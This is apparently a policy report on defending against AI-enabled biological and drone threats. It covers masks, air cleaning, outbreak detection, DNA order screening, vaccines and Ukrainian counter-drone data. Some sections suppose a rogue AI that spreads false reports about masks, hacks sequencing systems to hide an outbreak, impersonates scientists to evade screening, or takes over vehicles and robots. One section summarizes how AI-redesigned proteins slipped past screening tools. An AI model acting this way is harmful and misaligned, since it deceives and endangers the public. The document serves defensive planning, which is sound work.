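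Glycol vapor needs even less equipment, since people can evaporate glycol from a humidifier or a wet towel. Propylene glycol, used in stage fog, and triethylene glycol, used in processing natural gas, seem to dry out microbes and disrupt their membranes. The vapor works at concentrations too low to see. Snyder-Beattie says 1940s studies found a 10,000-fold reduction in airborne pathogens, but he expects only about a 30-fold reduction in real buildings because fresh air keeps diluting the vapor. The United States already makes enough triethylene glycol to treat all its industrial floor space. He considers it very safe, though he wants more research on long-term exposure.

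Showing that cleaning the air prevents disease is harder than showing that it kills microbes. *The Environmental Control of Epidemic Contagion* (Wells and colleagues, 1942) describes schools near Philadelphia with ultraviolet lamps in some classrooms. During a measles epidemic, about 13 percent of susceptible children in those classrooms caught the disease, compared with 54 percent in classrooms without lamps. A later trial in rural New York found little benefit, perhaps because the children also mixed on school buses, where the lamps couldn't protect them. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) tested ultraviolet units in Australian nursing homes and found about 9 percent fewer respiratory infections, a difference that could be due to chance.

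Patel and colleagues' main calculation combines masks with clean air. They imagine a worker who spends 100 hours in crowded rooms with one infectious person for every ten cubic meters. Each infectious person breathes out 10,000 infectious particles an hour, and one particle is enough to cause an infection. With one air change an hour, the air would hold 1,000 particles per cubic meter. The worker breathes about a cubic meter an hour, and so would inhale 100,000 particles in total. To bring that down to one,

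(factor of the patient's mask) × (factor of the worker's mask) × (air changes per hour) ≥ 100,000.

If both masks have a factor of 200, the factors multiply to 40,000 and 2.5 air changes an hour are enough. If both have a factor of 100, the room needs 10 air changes an hour. With the regulators' figure of 10 for each mask, it would need 1,000, over five times what the far-UVC lamps achieved.

Even when the condition holds exactly, workers inhale one particle on average, and about 63 percent inhale at least one. Cutting that to 5 percent requires about 20 times as much protection. But Patel and colleagues deliberately chose extreme numbers, and most workers would spend far less time near infectious people than this. They estimate that 10 million portable filters, costing $500 million, could clean the air in all vital workplaces.

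Homes may matter more than workplaces. In the masking example, a tenth of transmission happens while people are unmasked. Halving that tenth lowers the number of people each patient infects from 1.5 to 0.75, so the outbreak shrinks. Filters and vapor could plausibly halve transmission in a shared living room. They would do less for two people who share a bed, because particles can pass from one person to the other before any device removes them.

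### Noticing a disease before anyone is sick

Masks help only if people know they need them. A virus that took years to cause serious symptoms could infect most of the world before doctors noticed. HIV circulated for decades before its discovery in the 1980s, and it does not even spread through the air.

A test for a known virus checks a sample for that virus's genetic code. *Metagenomic sequencing* reads all the genetic material in a sample, so analysts can detect a pathogen they weren't looking for. A computer compares fragments of this material with the genetic code of known organisms and searches for unfamiliar code that appears more often each day.

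Patel and colleagues estimated how much sequencing this takes. In their swab system, 10,000 volunteers a day provide nasal swabs, and laboratories read 515 million genetic fragments. By the time 1 percent of the population is infected, the results from the previous day's swabs would include about 3,300 fragments of the virus. About 100 of these would contain any given short stretch of its genetic code, which the study assumes is enough to raise an alarm. The swab system would cost about $129 million a year, and a second system, sequencing waste from aircraft at ten international airports, would cost about $131 million. These figures are rough, and the study's summary gives 16 million fragments for the swabs instead of 515 million.

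Snyder-Beattie aims to detect an outbreak when 0.1 percent of people have been infected. If infections double every three days, the virus would then reach everyone in about ten doublings, or 30 days. The table uses the same simple model, which ignores the slowdown as a virus runs out of people to infect. Patel and colleagues assume a doubling time of 1.6 days, about as fast as Covid seemed to spread in China after the government lifted its restrictions.

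| Share infected at detection | Days left if infections double every 3 days | Days left if they double every 1.6 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 11 |
| 0.1% | 30 | 16 |
| 0.01% | 40 | 21 |

Each step down the table requires about ten times as much sequencing and gains five to ten days. Once a system can detect an outbreak at 0.1 percent, delivering masks faster may be a cheaper way to gain the next few days.

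Officials would also have to spend some of those days interpreting the alarm, because an unfamiliar sequence does not show how dangerous the virus is. If 0.1 percent of Americans were infected, that would be about 340,000 people, and perhaps none of them would be ill. Few governments would close schools when nobody was ill. They could start with less disruptive steps, such as sending respirators to essential workers, and delay measures such as school closures until scientists studying the virus had stronger evidence.

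### What exists so far

The United States was far from ready in 2025. Its national stockpile ran a pilot program for elastomeric respirators in 2021, but Patel and colleagues found no sign that it held close to 16 million respirators that filter exhaled air, or enough portable air cleaners. Snyder-Beattie was setting up a nonprofit to make and deliver masks, and wanted every essential worker to have access to one within 24 hours.

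Detection had advanced further. American health agencies already sampled wastewater and arriving air travelers, though mostly to look for known pathogens. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a research group, was testing methods for detecting unknown ones. In January 2025 the British government announced a program to sequence samples from hospital patients with severe respiratory infections. The program could become the best example of broad, large-scale detection, but it would miss a virus that had not yet made anyone ill.

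### A rogue AI as the attacker

A rogue AI could study these defenses before it attacked, but redesigning a virus's genes would not get the virus through a filter. Snyder-Beattie considered microscopic robots that burrow through filters, but he doubts they could carry enough energy.

Releasing several pathogens together would make vaccines much harder to develop, but the same masks and air cleaners would still work. Successive releases would strain these defenses more. The US government's goal is to have vaccines for everyone within 130 days of recognizing a threat. Three pathogens, each released as the previous vaccine became available, would keep people in masks for 390 days even if the government met that goal every time. Mask filters last about six months in use, so each worker would need three sets.

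The AI would probably do better to attack people's willingness and ability to use the equipment. It could spread false reports that the masks were defective, or disrupt deliveries. It could also break into the computers that analyze the sequencing data and hide the outbreak. Detection is the most vulnerable of the three defenses because it depends on software and on officials trusting the results. Separate laboratories could reduce this risk by analyzing the same samples on computers that share no network. A power cut would stop fans and lamps but would not affect respirators people already had at home, so it makes sense to hand out masks in advance, although people would lose some.

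Masks do not protect crops. Diseases that infect only plants often spread slowly, and Snyder-Beattie says bacteria may take more than a year to cross an orchard. Insects or deliberate releases in many places could speed the spread. In recent years the world's cereal stocks have equaled about 30 percent of annual consumption, or less than four months' supply, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The first three pillars do not provide the bigger reserves, more varied crops or farm monitoring that defending against an attack on food would require.

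Good defenses could also make biological weapons less attractive to an AI, Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours. An AI cannot catch a disease, so it lacks one reason states have to avoid using such weapons, though an early AI would still depend on human workers. Snyder-Beattie says an AI might gamble on an attack anyway and rebuild afterward, perhaps following the first attack with others.

### Mirror bacteria

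Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. *Mirror bacteria* would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made them, but scientists worry that immune systems, which evolved to respond to ordinary molecules, would fail to recognize them. They might infect people, animals and plants, and could persist in soil and dust. Snyder-Beattie put the chance that a release would be catastrophic at more than 10 percent but probably not more than 80 percent.

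This threat weakens all three defenses. People could catch the bacteria from the wind, so distancing would not be enough and masking patients would no longer help. Standard sequencing might miss the bacteria because the ordinary enzymes laboratories use cannot copy mirror DNA. Patel and colleagues assume people would still notice quickly, when plants and animals near the release began to die.

How much protection people would need depends on how many of the bacteria are in the air. Patel and colleagues assume an average of 10,000 per cubic meter outdoors in the first year. A person who breathed that air all year would inhale about 88 million. If a single bacterium can cause an infection, someone who works outside for four hours a day would need a protection factor of at least 15 million. A respirator with a factor of 200 falls far short of that. Patel and colleagues suggest sealed suits with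 their own air supply.

Snyder-Beattie expects only trace amounts of mirror bacteria in most places and thinks there is a decent chance that a factor of 100 would be enough. For that to be enough for the same outdoor worker, the air would have to contain less than one bacterium per 15 cubic meters, making it about 150,000 times cleaner than Patel and colleagues assume. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth, because that depends on how well such bacteria would grow in soil and inside animals.

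People would also need somewhere to eat and sleep. The study proposes putting tents inside sealed buildings, with fans that draw in air through filters and keep the pressure higher than outside, so that air leaks out rather than in. In theory, the outer building alone has a protection factor of 200 million, assuming no inward leaks. By the study's formula, if unfiltered air leaks in at a thousandth of the rate at which the fans supply filtered air, the factor falls to about 2,000. Gusts of wind or an opened door could plausibly cause such a leak.

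Even a perfect shelter would protect people only until the food ran out, and mirror bacteria might keep killing crops. Prevention therefore matters more for mirror bacteria than for an ordinary virus. Snyder-Beattie says that most of the scientists who once wanted to build mirror bacteria now oppose doing so, and that this may have cut the risk by half to three-quarters. Most of his program's budget went to prevention.

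### Trials that could prove the plan wrong

The cheapest useful experiment is to give respirators to randomly chosen workers who have never worn one and measure how many particles get in and out. If 5% of them get a protection factor below 10, a stockpile will also need quick fit tests and several sizes of respirator.

Patel and colleagues propose a larger trial in isolated military barracks. People in some barracks would use masks, air cleaning and strict rules while people in others lived normally, and researchers would track colds, flu and Covid in both groups. If those viruses kept spreading in the protected barracks, the plan would have failed. If they died out, that wouldn't show that the plan could stop a more contagious virus. For example, a 90 percent reduction in transmission would stop a virus that normally passes from each patient to three others, because the number would fall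 to 0.3, but a virus that starts at 15 would still spread at 1.5. The researchers should therefore measure how far transmission falls, and look for a drop of more than 93 percent.

To test detection, researchers could put harmless viruses into aircraft toilets, in the amounts that infected passengers would leave, without telling the analysts when. A full drill could then measure how many power station workers have a working respirator a day after the alarm, and how many are still wearing it properly a week later. To test protection against mirror bacteria, engineers could build one of the proposed shelters and measure how much harmless dust gets in on a windy day while people go in and out.

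## What AI adds to biodefense: screening, vaccines and drugs

Masks and clean air would protect people until vaccines and drugs were ready, and AI could shorten that wait. AI could also help prevent an attack by making it harder to buy the DNA for a dangerous pathogen. In both cases, AI speeds up computer work, such as comparing genetic sequences or designing a protein, far more than work in laboratories, hospitals and factories. OpenAI concedes this limit in its June 2026 biodefense plan, writing that "biology is physical."

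### How companies screen DNA orders

Biologists often order long stretches of DNA from synthesis companies, which make the requested sequence and ship it within days. DNA carries the instructions for proteins, and some proteins are toxins or help a virus infect people.

*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes how a careful company screens an order before filling it. Software compares both the ordered DNA and the protein it would produce with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and flags close matches for further review. The company also checks that the customer belongs to a real institution and has a plausible purpose, since a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a virus.

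The software recognizes known threats well. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in which every tool caught more than 95 percent of the dangerous sequences and classified more than 97 percent of all sequences correctly. But dangerous orders are rare, so most alarms are false. If 100 of every million orders are dangerous and a tool wrongly flags 3 percent of the rest, the company has to review about 30,000 harmless orders to find those 100. These reviews cost money, which gives a competitor that skips screening an advantage.

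### The 2025 test

AI that designs proteins can defeat this kind of comparison by rewriting a protein's sequence while keeping roughly the same shape, and perhaps the same function. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* likens this to paraphrasing a sentence.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team led by Microsoft researchers used freely available AI software to redesign proteins of concern, then ran the results through the screening tools that DNA companies use. The tools could not reliably detect them. The team treated this like a software vulnerability and helped develop and deploy patches before publishing. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports that the patched software caught 97 percent of the redesigned sequences.

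The test took place on computers, so it does not show how many of the redesigned proteins would have worked. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cite laboratory experiments with harmless proteins in which current design software struggled to make a protein that both kept its function and looked different enough to escape the patched tools. They also tested the patched tools under harder conditions, where two of the four did well unchanged and the other two improved after further upgrades.

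They expect this protection to weaken as design software improves. A working protein that barely resembles any known one would pass a tool that checks for resemblance. Screening could instead predict what a sequence does, but no such system is ready for everyday use. DNA screening is therefore a continuing contest in which both sides use AI, much like the search for software flaws.

A screen that misses 3 percent of redesigned sequences can still be a strong deterrent, but only if somebody investigates the orders it flags. A person who kept trying would have about 32 orders flagged for every one that passed, assuming each order has the same chance of passing.

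### Who has to screen

Screening synthetic DNA orders was voluntary in the United States until the White House issued a new policy on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the policy requires researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, screen orders with NIST-verified software and report suspicious orders. New benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must block any job that a verified screening tool has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and an institution that violates it can lose its federal funding for up to five years.

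The policy doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to them. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American companies that make DNA, supported a legal requirement in June in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

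Wang (2026) reports two scientists' reservations about the policy in a Chinese news story, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the rules but thinks some key terms leave room for evasion. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules do not apply abroad or to the many benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter a pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA. However, Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers.

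IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* estimates that screening would meaningfully reduce risk if about 80 percent of suppliers did it, provided attackers can't tell which ones don't. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio aims to reach that level by 2030 and to have 90 percent of suppliers correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If both figures held and were independent, a dangerous order to a randomly chosen supplier would have about a 72 percent chance of being caught. Even so, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, accept that screening could become less robust than they had hoped. They believe nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

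How much screening helps depends on the attacker. A terrorist without a laboratory has to get past it, and so would a rogue AI, perhaps by impersonating a scientist, but a government that makes its own DNA can ignore it.

### From design to delivery

If prevention fails, people will need vaccines and drugs. The Covid vaccines have been the fastest to develop so far. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on January 11, 2020, and the United States authorized Moderna's vaccine 342 days later.

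| Stage | Time for Moderna's vaccine | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 days | Choosing a target and designing the vaccine, especially for an unfamiliar virus | Finding out whether the design works |
| First batch and laboratory tests | 63 days | Choosing the best candidates, analyzing results | Making doses, testing them in animals |
| Early human trials | 133 days | Planning, paperwork, data analysis | Recruiting volunteers, waiting for immune responses |
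| Large trial and authorization | 144 days | Finding trial sites, preparing and reviewing the data | Waiting for enough infections to compare the groups |
| Manufacture and delivery worldwide | More than a year | Planning production and shipments | Building factories, getting supplies, giving injections |

AI that designed the COVID-19 vaccine instantly would have saved two of the 342 days it took to develop. Design was quick because scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years and already knew which protein to target. AI could save far more time with a virus nobody understands well. Scientists have worked on an HIV vaccine for about 40 years without success, partly because they have not found a design that works.

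The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international vaccine funder, wants to have a vaccine ready for initial authorization and large-scale production within 100 days of recognizing a new threat. Human trials and regulatory review of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took 277 days, so it would have missed this target by almost six months even if the earlier stages had taken no time.

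Some of that delay is biological. Volunteers in Moderna's large trial got two doses 28 days apart, and researchers began counting infections two weeks after the second, so no infection counted for the first 42 days. Reaching 100 days would probably require regulators to accept faster evidence, such as antibody levels in the blood, for a vaccine that closely resembles an already tested one. Regulators do this with flu vaccines, which manufacturers update most years without a new trial of whether they prevent disease.

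New drugs usually take much longer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) gives an average of 10 to 15 years from finding a biological target to approval in the United States. If the search for a promising compound took four of twelve years and AI cut it to one, the drug would still take nine years. Drugs for the next pandemic therefore have to exist, at least in an early form, before it starts.

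### What Rosalind Biodefense has produced

OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense program gives outside groups access to GPT‑Rosalind, a model built for biology. In its May 2026 announcement, OpenAI named the first users and what they were working on:

- Fourth Eon Biosecurity, a screening company, is building software that judges DNA orders by their likely function.
- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is combining AI with simulations and experiments to find possible treatments.
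- The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model to sort through altered enzymes for use in treatments and in studying new threats.
- CEPI is using it for vaccine development, including work on the Ebola outbreak then under way.

Selected health and biodefense teams in the U.S. and allied governments also have access. In September OpenAI opened GPT‑Rosalind itself to eligible organizations around the world.

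The action plan that followed in June adds work on early warning, diagnostics and protective equipment, and includes a commitment to measure whether any of it helps. Neither the announcement nor the plan reports a measured improvement in biodefense, such as days saved on a vaccine.

The published results are about research skills. OpenAI tested GPT‑Rosalind on unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. The best of the model's ten attempts beat more than 95 percent of human experts' scores at predicting what RNA sequences do, and about 84 percent at designing new ones. A typical attempt would score lower, though that matters less if a laboratory can cheaply test all ten. In August Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*. A protein that binds to the surface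 of a virus can sometimes block infection, so designing proteins that bind to a target is a useful early step toward a drug.

### Three plans from 2026

Three American policy plans from the summer of 2026 favor stronger safeguards on AI and DNA synthesis but differ in emphasis.

RAND's plan concentrates on stopping the attacker. Axios describes its nine measures as limiting access to dangerous information and materials, detecting misuse and deterring attacks. Steph Guerra, the plan's lead author, would let only legitimate scientists use the biological data most open to misuse, much of which is now freely available. Restricting access could also slow research on treatments. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), published by RAND researchers in January, similarly organizes proposed safeguards around the steps an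 attacker would have to take.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which advises on American policy, mainly wants to develop new technology. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) made AI the sixteenth priority in the Commission's long-running research program. It calls for investment in disease surveillance, treatments, secure testing of AI models, adaptive DNA screening and tools to trace a pathogen to its maker. The Commission also wants AI design software to mark its output. Google DeepMind has shown this is possible with SynthID Bio, which NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes as a way to watermark AI-designed proteins without harming their function. But an attacker could use software that adds no watermark.

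Harvard's Belfer Center pays the most attention to what happens after an attack. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue that attackers will be less tempted if they expect a country to limit the damage and recover quickly. They propose an emergency authority to speed up clinical trials, prototype vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses, and a reserve of factories. They also want binding rules for AI models and a legal requirement to screen DNA by function. The screening requirement would need a long phase-in, because Wittmann and colleagues found that no function-predicting system was ready.

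Trials and factories cause most of the delay in vaccine timelines, which supports the Belfer Center's emphasis. Gronvall takes a similar view and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparations. But RAND's approach matters more for threats that no vaccine could stop in time.

### The remedy has to reach billions

Even if AI designs a vaccine as quickly as an attacker's AI designs a pathogen, factories still have to make the doses. Two doses for everyone in the world would be about 16 billion. Manufacturers made about 11 billion doses of Covid vaccine in 2021, and at that rate 16 billion would take 17 months. By the end of that year, more than half the world's people had received at least one dose, but fewer than a tenth of people in low-income countries had.

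Defenders also have to be more careful than attackers, who can skip safety trials. If a vaccine seriously harmed one person in 10,000, giving it to everyone in the world would harm 800,000 people. A trial that vaccinated 15,000 volunteers would produce only one or two such cases on average, so the problem could easily go unnoticed.

Attackers face physical limits too. The Bipartisan Commission cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific training wrote much better plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a leading AI model, but they would still have to carry out those plans in a laboratory. AI may therefore leave both sides waiting on laboratory work, and defenders must also supply vaccines and drugs to billions of people.

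### Could drugs and factories made in advance narrow the gap?

Defenders can do much of the slow work before an attack. A *broad-spectrum* drug works against many pathogens, so companies can test and stockpile it without knowing which one will come. Scientists had developed remdesivir, a partial success, before Covid existed, and American regulators authorized it in May 2020, seven months before they authorized any Covid vaccine. In one trial it cut hospital patients' typical recovery time from 15 days to 10, but a large World Health Organization trial found little effect on deaths. An attacker might also choose a pathogen that the stockpiled drugs do not affect.

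Keeping factories ready for a pandemic would shorten the wait for doses, but they can fail if they are rarely used. In 2012 the US government hired Emergent BioSolutions to keep a factory in Baltimore ready. When the company began large-scale production of Covid vaccines there, it contaminated up to 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with material from another vaccine. The Belfer Center's proposed reserve might avoid this problem, because its factories would make commercial products every day and so have practiced workers and working equipment. The proposal is modeled on an American program in which airlines use their planes for ordinary flights but promise them to the military in an emergency.

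Unannounced drills could show whether such a reserve works. A government would give manufacturers the sequence of a harmless virus they had never seen, then record how long they took to produce a vaccine that passed quality checks and how many doses they could make each day. Vaccinating every American twice takes about 680 million doses. Factories that began production on day 30 would have to make 6.8 million a day to meet the U.S. government's 130-day goal. A broad-spectrum drug should instead have to sharply reduce deaths in human trials against several families of viruses, including some that its designers had not considered.

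The same drills could measure what AI adds by giving only some teams the best available models and timing each stage. If the teams with AI finished their designs a week sooner but then waited just as long for trials and factory space, more money for AI design would do little to speed up the vaccine.

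## Defending against drones and robots directed by AI

Defenders may have only seconds to stop a drone. Some attack drones are small quadcopters that a pilot steers through a video headset. Ukrainian firms build them for $300 to $400 each, according to Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower*. Others are small airplanes that fly hundreds of kilometers and explode on their target. The best known is the Iranian-designed Shahed, which Russia builds under the name Geran. AI can guide either kind when a pilot can't, and it could let one person or AI system direct hundreds at once.

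### Detect, identify, stop

Ukraine finds Russian drones with radar, cameras and microphones that recognize the sound of a piston engine, as Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026) explains. Crews then have to work out whether they have found an attack drone, a bird, a friendly aircraft or one of the cheap decoys that Russia mixes into its attacks to make defenders waste ammunition.

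| Means | How it stops a drone | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Drowns out the pilot's radio signal or satellite navigation | The drone may need neither |
| Guns | Hit it with bullets or shells | A fast or high drone is soon out of reach |
| Interceptor drones | Chase it and collide or explode | They must be faster than the target, with a crew nearby |
| Missiles | Explode beside it | Expensive and scarce |
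| Lasers | Burn through its body | One target at a time, and fog or rain weakens the beam |
| High-power microwaves | Overload its electronics | Short range, and they can damage friendly equipment |

Jamming is cheap and can affect many drones at once, but fiber-guided and autonomous drones can avoid it. A fiber-guided drone unspools a hair-thin glass cable that carries the pilot's commands instead of radio, though the cable can snag and its length limits the drone's range. An autonomous drone needs no commands near the target, because an onboard computer recognizes the target through a camera. Smoke or a good decoy may fool the camera, but radio jamming doesn't affect it. As AI makes onboard guidance cheaper, defenders will have to rely more on destroying drones.

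### Lasers and microwaves

Lasers cost very little per shot (about £10 for Britain's DragonFire, by Britain's own estimate), but they have to hold their beam on each drone long enough to disable it. If a laser reaches 3 kilometers and needs five seconds per drone, it can destroy 12 drones in a row when they approach at 180 kilometers an hour, because they take a minute to cover that distance. At 350 kilometers an hour, it can destroy only six. Microwave weapons avoid this limit because they can hit many drones at once. In a 2025 demonstration, the American company Epirus disabled 49 small drones with one pulse.

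Israel has gone furthest in using lasers. Its soldiers shot down dozens of drones with prototypes in 2024, and its military received the first operational Iron Beam, a more powerful model, in December 2025. The US Army has sent small numbers of laser and microwave weapons abroad. But the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) attributes Ukraine's interceptions to aircraft, missiles, mobile gun crews, drone operators and jammers, and lists no laser or microwave weapons.

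### Ukraine in 2026

The share of Russian drones that Ukraine stopped rose from 80 percent in December 2025 to 90 percent in March 2026 (Kossov, 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*). It peaked at around 95 percent in May, when Russia launched nearly 7,500 drones (Rushton, 2026, *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*).

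Much of the success in defending against drones is due to interceptor drones such as the Sting, which costs about $2,500. Many interceptors have a camera and a computer that steer them in the last stage of the chase, so the crew needs less skill. One night in March, a two-person crew used Stings to shoot down 23 Shahed attack drones.

Russia responded with jet-powered drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) recorded about 350 launches in June and 1,500 in July. The first jet model flew at 300 to 350 kilometers an hour, twice as fast as the propeller version, and later models are faster. The fastest Ukrainian interceptors typically reached only 300 to 400 kilometers an hour, according to *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (ABC News, 2026). Gun crews that once had about a minute to react could now have as little as six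 seconds, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026).

In September Ukraine stopped only about 55 percent of Russia's jet-powered drones. By December 6 its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the figure at 80 percent or more, according to Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*. F-16 fighters, which were short of missiles, accounted for 40 percent of the jet-powered drones shot down. Drapatyi also said that Ukraine could stop 95 to 100 percent of propeller drones, depending on the weather. Official counts are lower, at 89 percent for October, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*, and 91 percent for the last full week of November, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down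 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*.

The interception rate can make a large change look small. At 95 percent, about 375 of May's drones got through. Owl Insight (2026), in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, a pseudonymous analyst's monthly tally, counts 6,421 launches in November, of which Ukraine stopped 82 percent. That leaves more than 1,100, or three times as many as in May from a smaller number of launches. (Some of them will have been decoys, or missed.)

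Russia also has weapons that these defenses rarely stop. Ukraine intercepted only 8 percent of Russia's ballistic missiles from September to November, according to the New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months*.

Nobody can calculate a comparable rate for Russia's defenses, because neither government publishes how many drones Ukraine launches. Russia's defense ministry claimed to have downed 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November, but Owl Insight considers the Russian figures heavily manipulated, since photographs and videos keep showing damaged targets. Ukraine's figures also come from a government at war, though it at least reports its failures.

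### Why one large attack is worse than many small ones

Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain, devised a simple model of missile battles between ships, which he set out in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (Hughes, 1995). It works for drones too:

losses = (shots that would hit − shots intercepted) ÷ hits needed per target.

Suppose an attacker sends 500 accurate drones against electrical substations, and defenders intercept 95 percent of them. The other 25 get through. If it takes five hits to destroy a substation, the country loses five substations.

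Now suppose the attacker saves up drones and sends 1,000 in one night. The model subtracts a fixed number of interceptions, not a percentage, because crews have a limited number of interceptors ready and limited time to launch them. If they can stop at most 475 drones, 525 get through, 21 times as many as before, and the country could lose 105 substations. If they could still stop 95 percent, 50 would get through. Real defenses probably fall somewhere between these two results. Russia does concentrate its attacks, which ranged from 96 to 707 drones in November.

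Besides adding interceptors, defenders can increase the number of hits each target can take. If a concrete wall lets a substation survive nine hits instead of four, losses fall by half. Because the wall is a passive defense, it works equally well against jets, fiber-guided drones and future drones, provided they carry a similar charge.

### What each side pays

The 500 drones in the example would cost the attacker about $25 million, at Just Security's upper figure of $50,000 for a Shahed. If defenders use two Stings for each of the 475 they stop, they spend $2.4 million. Stopping the same 475 with one Patriot missile each would cost over $1.4 billion, at more than $3 million per missile. Defenders would also run out of Patriots. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, made about 600 of the most advanced Patriot missiles in 2025, while Ukraine fired about 700 in four winter months. Livingstone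 (2026) reports in *These are Ukraine’s $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* that when Iran attacked Persian Gulf states with Shaheds in March 2026, the United States and its allies spent billions of dollars on missiles in three days before asking for Ukraine's help.

The important figure for the attacker is the cost per drone that gets through, which is the price of a drone divided by the share that defenders miss. The table uses $50,000 for a propeller drone and an assumed $150,000 for a jet drone, since Meduza reports that jets cost several times as much.

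| 2026 | Propeller drones stopped | Cost per drone that gets through | Jets stopped | Cost per jet that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 95% | $1,000,000 | few in use | – |
| September | – | – | 55% | $330,000 |
| October | 89% | $450,000 | 66% | $440,000 |
| November 22–28 | 91% | $560,000 | 77% | $650,000 |

On these assumptions, jet drones were better value for Russia than propeller drones in September, but no longer were by late November. This may be one reason Russia began sending more propeller drones again in the autumn. But each drone of either kind that got through still cost Russia less than a propeller drone that got through in May, so it is too early to call this a victory for defense.

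Stopping a jet drone can also cost the defender between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the weapon (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*). New interceptor drones have hit jet drones, but manufacturers said in October that building enough interceptors and training pilots could take up to six months. Volodymyr Zelensky said in a speech that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027 (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*).

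An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute objects that this kind of accounting leaves out the attacks that never happen because expensive air defense keeps enemy bombers away. That is a good reason to own Patriot missiles, but not to fire them at Shahed drones when something cheaper would do.

### Drones launched from inside the country

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with 117 small drones that its agents had smuggled into Russia. The drones were in wooden cabins on the backs of trucks, whose drivers apparently did not know what they were carrying. Near the airfields, the cabin roofs opened by remote control, and pilots controlled the drones through Russian mobile phone networks.

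Just Security reports that the drones cost about $117,000 and damaged or destroyed more than 40 aircraft, at bases where the planes were worth over $7 billion in total. American officials estimated at the time that the attack had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10 of them. Even by that lower estimate, the damage was worth far more than the drones, although the $117,000 excludes the trucks and a year and a half of preparation.

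Air defenses usually have time to react because attackers come from far away. A Shahed that crosses a border 500 kilometers away takes almost three hours to arrive, but a quadcopter launched from a truck 5 kilometers away takes only a few minutes. Only defenses at the airfield, such as guns, nets or concrete hangars, could have stopped the attack, and many of the bombers were parked in the open. Russia now often shuts down mobile internet when it expects drones, which would hinder a similar attack but not one by autonomous drones.

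Terrorists could use the same method on a smaller scale, and most countries protect their power stations and stadiums far less than Russia protected its bombers.

### Would a rogue AI need its own drones?

A rogue AI would have trouble building a drone fleet in secret. It would need suppliers, workers and explosives, and each gives people a chance to notice. Even in Ukraine, which has more than 500 drone makers, almost 89 percent of them depend on Chinese parts. The AI could order a few hundred drones through a front company and hire unsuspecting drivers, but that would make it about as dangerous as a well-funded terrorist group.

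Taking over machines that already exist might be easier. In 2015 two researchers used a Jeep's mobile connection to take control of it on a highway and cut its transmission. The manufacturer then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw in robots from the Chinese company Unitree that let an infected robot infect others within Bluetooth range. Factories are vulnerable too. Germany's cybersecurity agency reported in 2014 that hackers had interfered with a steel mill's controls, which kept workers from shutting down a blast furnace properly and caused massive damage.

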